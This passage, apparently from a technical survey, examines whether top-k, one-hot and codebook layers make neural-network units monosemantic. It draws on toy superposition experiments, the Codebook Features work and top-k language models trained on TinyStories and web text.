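In the four-feature example, each feature predicts a different token, so merging A with B costs exactly as much as merging A with D. Real features often make similar predictions. In a method for clustering data, Slonim and Tishby, in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, derive how much predictive information is lost when two groups become one:

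(pᵢ + pⱼ) × JS(i, j)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the frequencies of the two groups, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much their predictions differ. It is zero when the predictions are identical and at most ln 2 for a pair. If the model makes the best possible prediction from the active unit, merging two features on a one-hot unit raises the cross-entropy loss by exactly the amount above.

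Suppose a layer with two one-hot units must handle four equally common kinds of text. In Scottish weather reports, the next word is "rain" 60 per cent of the time and "snow" 40 per cent, and in Norwegian ones the percentages are swapped. In French recipes, the next word is "butter" 60 per cent of the time and "oil" 40 per cent, and in Italian ones the percentages are also swapped.

| Division of the texts | Loss |
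|---|---|
| All weather reports on one unit, all recipes on the other | 0.69 |
| Scottish weather on one unit, everything else on the other | 1.16 |
| Scottish weather and French recipes on one unit, Norwegian weather and Italian recipes on the other | 1.37 |

Four separate units would lower the loss only to 0.67, so merging the related texts adds almost nothing to it. Pairing unrelated texts is barely better than having no layer, which gives a loss of 1.39. It is also worse than giving one kind of text its own unit, the reverse of the result in the original example.

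Cross-entropy with one winner therefore favours broad units over narrow ones, but also related groups over random ones. A unit that responds to all weather reports is polysemantic if Scottish and Norwegian reports are separate features and monosemantic if "weather report" is the feature. The arbitrary mixture of past-tense verbs, dogs and Korean text on unit A of the mixed layer would raise the loss in a one-hot layer, unless the three happened to predict similar next words.

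Features with similar predictions are often related in meaning too. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues grouped words by how often they occurred with other words, to predict the next word, in *Class-based n-gram models of natural language*. The groups looked syntactic or semantic depending on the statistics used. But a preposition in a chess book and one in a contract might share a unit just because both often come before "the".

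Merging loses especially little when the task needs little information. Slonim and Tishby took 5,765 different strings, mostly words, from two online discussion groups about religion and atheism, and clustered them by how well they predicted which group a message came from. Reducing them to 50 clusters lost only about 0.1 per cent of the information about the group. The strings in a cluster, 115 on average, only needed to be similar in how strongly they indicated one group over the other.

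The neurons in the one-hot models of Bricken and colleagues may thus have been broad but coherent, or mixtures with no recognisable theme. Bricken and colleagues say only that the neurons were not cleanly interpretable. Training can also produce a grouping that is far from the best one.

### More than one winner

A second active unit can lower the loss because the model adds the two units' output vectors before turning its scores into probabilities. Fifteen units form 105 pairs, enough to give each of 100 mutually exclusive features its own pair. If each unit adds the same score s to the tokens of all its features, the correct token gets 2s and every other token gets s or nothing, so the loss approaches zero as s grows. With k = 1, the same 15 units can't get the loss below about 1.90.

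The units are still polysemantic, with 13 or 14 features each, but the layer as a whole is no longer ambiguous. The pairs can also be arbitrary. When only one unit wins, its output vector has to suit every feature that shares the unit, so it is better to group related features. A second winner can correct the prediction, which leaves much less reason for features on the same unit to be related. Raising k from 1 to 2 can therefore make single units harder to interpret, at least if each input has only one feature.

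If several features are present at once, shared codes use up the limit on active units and start to cause false matches, which is a reason to give each feature its own unit. If there are enough units for every feature, dedicated units also bring the loss to zero. The argument of Bricken and colleagues is therefore strongest for a layer that can't keep everything the next prediction depends on. It shows that extreme sparsity is not enough to produce monosemantic neurons, but not that neurons in a wide layer with k = 8 must be polysemantic. Recent top-k language models with high interpretability scores don't contradict this argument.

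### Vector quantization

Engineers have long used single-winner layers under the name of vector quantization. The layer has a codebook, a list of K learned vectors called codes. It compares its input x with every code and passes on the nearest one in place of x:

j* = argminⱼ ‖x − eⱼ‖², output = e_j*

Expanding the squared distance shows that the nearest code is the one with the largest value of x·eⱼ − ½‖eⱼ‖². This is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, as in an ordinary unit, so the lookup is a winner-take-all layer with K units. (A mixture-of-experts model that routes each token to one sub-network makes a similar choice.) The choice of a code has no useful gradient, so training usually passes the gradient back as if the lookup weren't there.

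The winning code contributes the same vector however well it matches. In an ordinary top-k layer, the contribution also depends on the unit's activation, so one unit can represent several features at different strengths. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives an example in which a later layer computes the scores x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from one activation x. The first score is highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. A winner-take-all layer with graded activations can therefore represent more features than it has units, so even k = 1 excludes superposition only if the activations are either on or off.

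The size of the codebook limits how much information one lookup can convey. According to Tamkin and colleagues, one code from a list of 10,000 carries at most 14 bits. If a layer instead adds up the k nearest codes, the limit rises to 91 bits for k = 8 and 804 bits for k = 100. Both are still much less than the 4,096 bits in 1,024 numbers stored at four bits each.

### Codebook Features

Tamkin and colleagues inserted such codebooks into pretrained transformers, the standard kind of language model. They placed them after the attention heads, which move information between tokens, after the feed-forward blocks, or both. Each codebook replaced its input with the sum of the k codes whose directions were most similar to the input's. They then trained the whole network further on its usual cross-entropy loss, plus a squared-error term that kept the codes close to the activations they replaced.

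The first test used an artificial language with known features. A machine moves at random among 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each state leads to ten others. The transformer receives the state numbers one digit at a time and predicts the next digit. It had four layers of 128 neurons each, too few for each of the 686 combinations of a state and the following digit in the language to have its own neuron.

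With k = 1 and 10,000 codes in each codebook, Tamkin and colleagues found many codes that responded to a single state. One code in the third feed-forward block, for example, responded to the 0 in state 40. They then tested each state code as a detector for its state against the best neuron, set to detect the same share of cases. When a code was active, its state was present 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the neurons.

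The codes also affected the network's output. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with those for another in the feed-forward blocks, the predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Changing a single block had a much smaller effect, so the network stored the state in several places.

This test favoured single-winner units, because each codebook had 10,000 codes, far more than the number of states. With only 50 codes, some states would have had to share. The codebooks also had about 80 times as many units as the layers had neurons, so comparing the two doesn't show how one winner differs from many at equal width.

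Some states shared a code even though most codes were unused. Almost all codes in the early codebooks responded to only one state, but a smaller proportion did in later layers. States that shared a code there had much more similar next-digit predictions than random pairs of states. The merge-cost formula predicts this result, since merging features with the same predictions adds no loss. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that later layers represent the coming prediction more than the current state. Spare codes therefore don't guarantee one feature per code, although a code that stands for a prediction may still have a clear meaning.

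The bottleneck was costly in this network. The table shows how often the transitions that each model generated were valid.

| Codebooks | Codes active per codebook | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 128 | 95.8% |

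Tamkin and colleagues analysed the codes of the model that scored 63.7 per cent. Models with larger limits regained most of the performance, but there is no matching precision figure for their codes.

### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to two models of ordinary text, both small by today's standards: a one-layer model of children's stories with 21 million parameters and a 24-layer model of Wikipedia articles with 410 million. With k = 8 on every attention head, the larger model predicted 46.7 per cent of next tokens correctly, down from 50.5 per cent without codebooks. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks did equally well, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. Raising k to 64 brought accuracy up to 48.4 per cent.

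Many codes had recognisable themes, such as months after a preposition, names beginning with B, or fighting. Some were active near the relevant word but not on it. The fighting code, for instance, could be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring "quarrel".

Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, then measured how often each code was active on a match. The codes' average precision was more than 30 per cent higher than that of the best neurons. The researchers point out that this comparison could favour the codes, because they selected ones that looked interpretable. The result shows that some codes are much cleaner than any neuron, but it doesn't show what share of all codes is clean.

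Activating chosen codes also changed what the models wrote. Normally, 7.5 per cent of the larger model's texts contained words related to football. Tamkin and colleagues found 18 football codes, spread over eight attention heads. When they activated all 18 in place of the weakest matches in those heads, the figure rose to 47.5 per cent. When they filled all eight places in each of these heads with copies of a single football code, it reached 95 per cent. These results show that a code promotes a topic, but they don't rule out other meanings, since a code for both football and tax law might also produce more texts about football.

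At k = 8, codes could in principle work in combination. Tamkin and colleagues give a hypothetical example where codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. They think complicated combinations are hard to produce when codes are selected by a simple measure of similarity. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they acknowledge that some of their codes represent several features.

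### Recent codebooks

Later researchers have mostly used squared error to fit codebooks to the hidden states of language models, without changing the models themselves. Their results are therefore better evidence of how well one code can summarise a hidden state than of how a single-winner limit affects a language model during training.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, assigned a code to each word at one layer and used the codes to help reconstruct a higher layer. They wanted to avoid spreading a concept over several latents, as sparse autoencoders do. In models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive review. Of the words assigned the first code, 91 per cent came from negative reviews, and of those assigned the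 second, 97 per cent came from positive reviews.

Most codes were less clear-cut. In the two-class tasks, 60 to 76 per cent of the words assigned to a code typically came from its main class, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This percentage doesn't prove how many meanings a code has. A code for actors' names would have a single meaning but score about 50 per cent, and a code with a high score could still have several meanings.

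Fourteen people also tried to guess the model's verdict on a film review from a picture of the words that shared a code. They were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when a standard clustering method grouped the words. The test covered only 19 reviews, and each picture came from the code of the most influential word in the review, so the result provides little evidence about the rest of the codebook.

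Garg and colleagues also varied the number of codes and measured the effective number in use, which gives rarely used codes less weight. The effective number was 30 with 50 codes, 139 with 400, and 185 with 1,200. They say that small codebooks force several concepts to share a code, while large ones may split the space into fragments. The usage figures are consistent with this, but they don't directly measure how many concepts each code represents.

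A learned codebook may not find much clearer groups than ordinary clustering. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the two by removing a concept's direction from the hidden state and measuring the change in the model's confidence. On film reviews, the average change was 0.060 for codes and 0.023 for K-means clusters in the language model Llama 2, but 0.493 and 0.499 in the older model RoBERTa. When language models ranked the explanations, codes came first in some tests and clusters in others.

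Other researchers interpret codes in sets. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025) studies image generators that build pictures from codes. It describes a search that chooses a code for each position in part of an image, and it explains a concept by the resulting set. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, trained language models to reason in code sequences up to 20 times shorter than the written reasoning. They describe each code as an interpretable unit of meaning, but the decoder that turns the codes back into text reads the whole sequence, so it could recover the text even if a code meant something different in every sequence.

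## Small networks trained on known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so we can't count exactly how many of them a neuron or a code represents. A researcher who trains a small network on artificial data can invent the features, usually as single numbers that are zero when the feature is absent. The researcher also decides how often each feature occurs, which ones occur together and how many neurons the hidden layer has. After training, the researcher can easily turn on one feature at a time and see which neurons respond.

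### Rare features share neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons can compute this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement.

They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features exactly. Each feature was present with a fixed probability and, when present, had a random value between −1 and 1. The loss was squared error, with each feature counting 20 per cent less than the one before it.

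| Chance that a feature is present | Features present on average | Neurons after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | All monosemantic |
| 0.3 | 30 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A small number highly polysemantic |
| 0.01 | 1 | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All highly polysemantic |

Sharing neurons between features does the most harm when several of those features are present together. If every feature becomes half as frequent, the benefit of representing an extra one halves, but features that share neurons occur together only a quarter as often.

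The exact frequencies in the table depend on how the loss weights the features. The 20 most important features carry almost 99 per cent of the total weight, so a network trained on frequent features can ignore the other 80 with little increase in loss. Neurons that represented the most important features tended to stay monosemantic when other neurons did not.

Many neurons had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while weaker activations came from a mix of features. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would have overestimated how specific these neurons were to one feature.

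Elhage and colleagues also worked out one way that features share a neuron. The neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and its output weights are ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and a small error of ¼ for A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output for A but a false output of 4 for B. A second neuron responds to A and pushes the output for B below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. In a top-k layer, this correction would use up a second of the k active units.

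Sparse data and a sparse layer therefore have opposite effects on whether features share neurons. A low k works only if few features matter on each input, but rare features are also the ones that can share neurons with the least interference.

### Similar losses, very different neurons

Rare features need not share neurons if there are enough neurons for all of them. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues are an example. They had to recover 512 features that a fixed random matrix had compressed into 64 numbers.

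To measure selectivity, they turned on each feature alone at full strength and calculated, for every neuron,

r = largest activation / sum of activations over all features

A neuron with activation 0.8 for one feature, 0.2 for another and zero for the rest has r = 0.8. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only if r was above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons and the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron. Another five had two, and the remaining four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, yet the loss was the same, so the loss alone can't show which kind of code a network has learned.

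The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so they did not respond to weak input. This helps because the features are compressed into 64 dimensions, where random directions typically overlap by about one eighth. A neuron aligned with one feature's direction therefore also receives a little input from the others. Without a bias, it would respond to about half of the other 511 features, and r would be only about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.4, most such neurons would respond to no other feature. In one trained network, the monosemantic neurons began to respond at a feature strength of about 0.4.

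Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by starting all biases near −1 and letting them shrink slowly towards zero. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well at its best strength, but a stronger penalty hurt performance and a weaker one left more polysemantic neurons. A top-k step also removes weak activations, so it might help in a similar way. But if an input has far fewer than k features, weak activations can fill the remaining places.

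Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features. After that, the loss barely changed, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. Negative initial biases raised the loss slightly in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it in larger ones. Specialisation therefore raised the loss when neurons were scarce, which is consistent with the cross-entropy argument for one-hot layers.

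Even the most monosemantic networks, which had 64 inputs, had about 65 neurons that responded to many features. Jermyn and colleagues found 33 such neurons when they used 32 inputs and 130 when they used 128. Together, these neurons raised every output slightly in proportion to the strength of its feature, a correction that all features needed. A neuron can therefore respond to hundreds of features without being part of an arbitrary code for any of them.

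These networks became less monosemantic as features became more frequent, whereas the absolute-value networks became more so. Monosemantic neurons became much rarer as the average number of features present approached 64, the number of inputs, and almost none remained at 128. By then the 64 inputs no longer contained enough information to recover the features exactly. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature had its own input, but there were too few neurons. The effect of frequency on sharing therefore depends on whether inputs or neurons are in short supply.

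Jermyn and colleagues also tried an absolute-value task with 2,048 neurons for 512 compressed features, and the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Sharing neurons brought no advantage with four neurons per feature, but it is the only way to represent every feature when there are only 40 neurons for 100 features.

### Features that land on the same neuron

*Incidental polysemanticity* showed that features can end up sharing a unit by accident even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. The network has m ≥ n hidden units for n features and uses the same weight matrix W to encode and decode, so its output is ReLU(WWᵀx). Each input contains a single feature, and an L1 penalty of strength λ keeps the hidden activations sparse.

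At first, every feature has a small random weight on every unit. If we ignore interference from other features and a constant factor, a positive weight w of feature i changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the list of that feature's weights. The first term is larger for larger weights, while the penalty is the same for all of them. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. As the feature becomes better represented, ‖Wᵢ‖ approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. The unit with the largest weight at the start usually wins.

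This process can assign two features to the same unit. By the earlier calculation, about n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs of features should start on the same unit, and the half whose weights have opposite signs can stay there. In the other half, where the signs match, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the unit. This leaves about n²/(4m) shared units.

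*Incidental polysemanticity* reports that this formula fits experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 units fairly well. The formula predicts about 64 shared units in the smallest network and four in the largest. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 units, so widening the layer is an inefficient remedy. The paper suggests copying a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy takes one feature, but it does not test this.

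A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features with opposite signs are present at once, they cancel in the shared unit and the network loses both. The researchers agreed that this matters but replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. They had not measured how often features can coincide before sharing disappears. Lecomte reports in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can also produce this kind of sharing, so the L1 penalty isn't the only possible cause.

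In this network, units compete for a feature over the course of training until one unit represents it. In a top-k layer, units compete to be among the k active units on each input. If k is 8 and an input has one feature, eight units can all represent that feature without exceeding the limit, whereas the L1 penalty would reduce them to one.

The top-k step may preserve accidental sharing of units between features. A unit outside the top k for an input has zero activation and normally gets no gradient from that input, so it can't learn to represent the feature instead. A unit that happens to respond strongly to pictures of both dogs and aeroplanes at the start gets trained on both. Whether it later stops responding to one of them depends on the loss and on how often other units are in the top k.

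### Neurons that specialise in clusters

*Revenge of Monosemanticity*, from August 2026, reports specialised neurons in networks with no limit on activity. In its simplest experiment, each input has 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers indicate the cluster, and the next 25 each matter in only one cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the network must output a function of the seventh of these numbers, such as its sine, and ignore the other 24. The last ten numbers never matter. The network has 4,096 hidden neurons and is trained on squared error, with no separate cluster labels.

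The study uses two scores. The specialisation score measures how closely a neuron's weights align with one cluster. It is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the plane spanned by the cluster's average position and the direction that determines the output. Neurons that score at least 0.9 count as specialised. The monosemanticity score, introduced earlier, is the share of a neuron's activation energy that comes from its own cluster. A neuron equally active on all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

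Another experiment used 50 clusters with overlapping directions. The table gives the share of active neurons (those that matter for the output) that specialised, and the share of these that got more than half their energy from their own cluster. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, meaning each neuron passes one weighted sum through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum.

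| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Of these, mostly one cluster | Specialised, 50 clusters | Of these, mostly one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 22.2% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 68.9% |

Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of active neurons that were both specialised and active mainly on one cluster. With ReLU, this was only about 10 per cent in the 25-cluster experiment and 22 per cent in the 50-cluster one. With ReGLU, it was about 42 and 75 per cent. The threshold is lenient, because a neuron with 51 per cent of its energy from one cluster passes. But the average scores of specialised neurons were often far above it, at 0.97 for ReLU and 0.985 for ReGLU with 50 clusters.

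The gap between GELU's two columns shows that a neuron's weights can match one cluster while the neuron still responds to many others. The study proves that, in a simplified ReLU network with small initial weights, every neuron's weights come to match a single cluster early in training, but it doesn't prove that the neuron is active only for that cluster.

Since each input belongs to just one cluster, the neurons never have to represent two clusters at once. The pressure to specialise probably comes from the task. A neuron that helps compute the output in cluster 7 depends on a number that is irrelevant in cluster 8. If it is also active in cluster 8, other neurons have to cancel its contribution. The layer also has at least 80 neurons per cluster, which is enough for each cluster to have its own. If two clusters needed the same function of the same number, the task would not push a neuron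 to specialise in one of them.

### When separate neurons save energy

A further theory explains when neurons that can't have negative activations should each represent one variable. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, study networks whose energy, the average sum of squared activations, is kept low. The weights are also limited, because otherwise the network could shrink its activations and compensate with larger weights.

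Suppose two variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1. One code uses a separate neuron for each, with activations s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where adding 1 keeps them from going negative. A mixed code uses (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, each plus the smallest constant that keeps it from going negative. If every combination of values is equally likely, both variables can be −1 at once, so the mixed neurons need a larger constant, √2. If instead |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 1, the variables never take extreme values together, and the mixed neurons need a constant of only 1/√2.

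| Combinations that occur | Energy, one variable per neuron | Energy, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Only those with \|s₁\| + \|s₂\| ≤ 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

Whittington and colleagues proved that separate neurons are best for independent variables in linear networks. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that correlated variables can also get separate neurons, if extreme values of one can occur with extreme values of the other. They also derived an exact condition for separate neurons to be optimal. In one example, removing a single data point made mixed neurons optimal instead.

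The same pattern appeared in networks with ReLU neurons. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on images with one lit pixel to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When they removed extreme combinations of region and position from the data, many neurons became mixed. Correlating region and position without removing any combinations caused much less mixing.

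The theory assumes more neurons than variables and perfect reconstruction, so it excludes superposition. Its proofs cover only codes that are linear in the variables. A correction to the paper by Whittington and colleagues gives a counterexample with four ReLU neurons, which respond to the positive and negative parts of (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each neuron is silent half the time, so it needs no added constant. This mixed code has an energy of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same total squared output weights.

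Four ReLU neurons that respond separately to the positive and negative parts of s₁ and s₂ also have an energy of 2/3. So once neurons can be inactive, separating the variables no longer lowers the energy in this example. The same could happen in a top-k layer, where most units are inactive on any input. Whittington and colleagues also found that a sparsity constraint did not separate the variables in their linear networks, and they attribute the effect of ReLU to non-negativity. This is evidence against assuming that every kind of sparsity makes neurons selective, although they did not test a top-k limit.

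### The missing top-k experiment

No one appears to have published a toy superposition experiment with an explicit top-k hidden layer. The gap is serious because such an experiment would show directly how k affects the number of features per neuron. Researchers have tested top-k autoencoders on artificial data, but these only have to reconstruct their input, not compute something new from it as a hidden layer does.

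The absolute-value task would be easy to adapt. With 100 features, the layer should have at least 200 neurons, so that each feature can have one for positive values and one for negative values. If each feature is present 3 per cent of the time, an input has three features on average, and a network with dedicated neurons needs one active neuron for each. The experiment could compare k = 6 with k = 60, using the same width and data. If neurons specialised only at k = 6, the limit would be the likely cause. If they specialised equally at both, the width or the task would be a better explanation. Repeating the comparison with 40 neurons would show what the limit does when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

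## Language models trained with top-k layers

Korznikov and colleagues varied both width and k, but in language models instead of toy networks. Their Sparse Transformer has five layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block that applies top-k after its ReLU. They trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven feed-forward widths (from 256 to 16,384 neurons) and five settings of k (8, 16, 32, 64 and unlimited).

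Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 models on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in very simple English. They used the same random seed and data order for every model.

Neurons that never reach the top k can't learn, so every 1,000 steps Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than five tokens in a million. This worked well except in the widest layers. With k = 8, 3.5 per cent of the neurons were dead after training at a width of 8,192, and 22.9 per cent at 16,384. Raising k to 16 reduced the share at 16,384 to 15.7 per cent. The researchers used the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8 for all further tests.

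### The cost of a small k

Across the 35 models, the loss roughly follows

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. By this formula, reducing k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that larger language models might be able to afford very sparse layers.

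The formula only roughly predicts the effect of k. It gives a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466, and this error is more than half the predicted effect of reducing k from 64 to 8. Removing the limit also has a larger effect than one would expect from the factor of 2.3. A dense model, meaning one with no top-k limit, matches the main model's loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the main model has.

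### Interpretability scores

The automated interpretability score is much higher for the top-k model than for any of the dense ones. The table gives averages over 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the top-k model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the top-k model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
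| Top-k, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Widening the dense layer from 256 to 8,192 neurons raises the score by about 0.1. Adding the top-k limit at that width raises it by another 0.2, so width alone doesn't explain the result.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a clear theme in each. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", one to stones and crystals, and one to the moral at the end of a story. However, the model has 40,960 neurons, and if one in ten had no clear theme, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12 per cent of the time.

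The inspection included weaker activations. A neuron that responds most strongly to "good" and "great" also responds weakly to "fun" and "sure", which fit the same theme. Another responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as when children see "something they had never seen before" and it turns out to be a dead bird. At about a tenth of its peak activation, it also responds to a passage in which a character regrets throwing away a telephone. A neuron's weak responses can be less specific than its strong ones, even when only eight neurons are active at once.

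The score gives little weight to such responses, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled the ten active test passages in proportion to activation strength. It also doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. If a neuron has two unrelated meanings, equally common and strong, and its description mentions only one, the language model recognises half of the active passages and rejects all the silent ones, which gives a score of 0.75. If the description mentions both meanings, the score can be 1.

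A layer could therefore score about as well as the top-k model even if many of its neurons were polysemantic. If half the neurons had one meaning and scored 1, and the other half had two meanings and scored 0.75, the average would be 0.875. But poor descriptions and wrong guesses also lower the scores of monosemantic neurons, so the true share of polysemantic neurons could be much smaller. A better test would be to describe each neuron's activating passages in separate groups and check whether the descriptions have anything in common.

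### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that could reproduce a single prediction. They ranked the neurons by their effect on the probability of the next token, then added them to the circuit until that token had at least 95 per cent of its normal probability with all other feed-forward neurons set to zero.

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons are enough for this prediction. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one responds to a character's hunger, and others promote "eat" directly. Setting these 11 neurons to zero reduces the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its normal value, while doing the same to 11 random neurons has almost no effect. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value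 makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

Of the 16 prompts tested, 15 needed no more than 50 neurons, with a median of 12. But other neurons could also support some predictions. In a prompt about a girl who brushed her hair and looked in something, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", yet the token kept 90 per cent of its probability when those three were removed.

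The top-k limit itself partly explains small circuits, since with five layers and k = 8, at most 40 neurons can be active on any token. A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has one meaning. In the mixed layer with k = 2, two units are enough to identify any input, although each unit serves three unrelated features.

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image-recognition transformers with an extra loss term that organises neurons spatially. The circuits became more concentrated, but the neurons' monosemanticity scores stayed the same. Ranka and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't capture real gains in interpretability. It is equally a reason not to infer monosemantic neurons from compact circuits.

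Korznikov and colleagues don't give circuit sizes for their dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control how ordinary language models match verbs to their subjects. Their circuit covers a whole benchmark, so its size isn't directly comparable with 12 neurons for a single prompt, but the result shows that circuits can be fairly small without a top-k limit.

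### Compressing the layer

In a further experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, dense layer to copy the outputs of the main model's middle feed-forward layer. The original layer had 8,192 neurons, while the dense layer had 1,024 and no limit on how many could be active. The dense layer's error was 7.8 per cent of the variance of the original layer's outputs.

To find which student neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, the researchers averaged the student's activations over all inputs that activated the teacher neuron. For each teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total activation. Each student neuron drew 80 per cent of its total from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron combined four unrelated teacher neurons, which dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions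 of time after "upon".

This looks like a combinatorial code, in which about 20 shared neurons represent each of the teacher's features. The two figures are one finding, because if 20 student neurons represent each of the 8,192 teacher neurons, each of the 1,024 student neurons must represent 160 teacher neurons on average. Both figures may be too high, because up to eight teacher neurons are active at once, and a student neuron activated by one of them is counted for all of them.

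Teacher neurons that were often active together tended to share student neurons, even though sharing does the most harm when features occur together. Some of this overlap comes from the measure, because the averages for two such teacher neurons include many of the same inputs. Comparing the weights partly avoids this problem. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher's weight vectors, emphasizing the teacher neurons it drew on most. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches.

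The experiment changed two things at once, since the student was narrower and had no top-k limit. Training a student with 1,024 neurons and k = 8 would have shown whether a hard limit keeps neurons monosemantic when there are too few of them, and training a dense student with 8,192 neurons would have shown what happens without the limit when there are enough.

### A limit on the hidden state

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) instead applied the top-k limit to the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They kept 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in every layer except the last two, which had no limit. They phased in the limit over the first fifth of training.

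Each unit is therefore a coordinate of the hidden state rather than a feed-forward neuron. Its task is harder because the units together must carry the information about the token that later layers use. A larger share of the units is also active, 3 or 6 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent in the Sparse Transformer.

The models were trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages, which are much more varied than TinyStories. The table shows their perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy loss), where lower is better.

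| Units in the hidden state | Layers | Dense | Top-k, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 |

In the largest model, the limit raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63, which is worse than the perplexity of a dense model with a third as many layers. Widening the hidden state helped more than adding layers. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the limit lowered the largest model's accuracy from 64 to 33 per cent, although Takahashi and colleagues say that its benchmark accuracy differed from the dense model's by only a few points.

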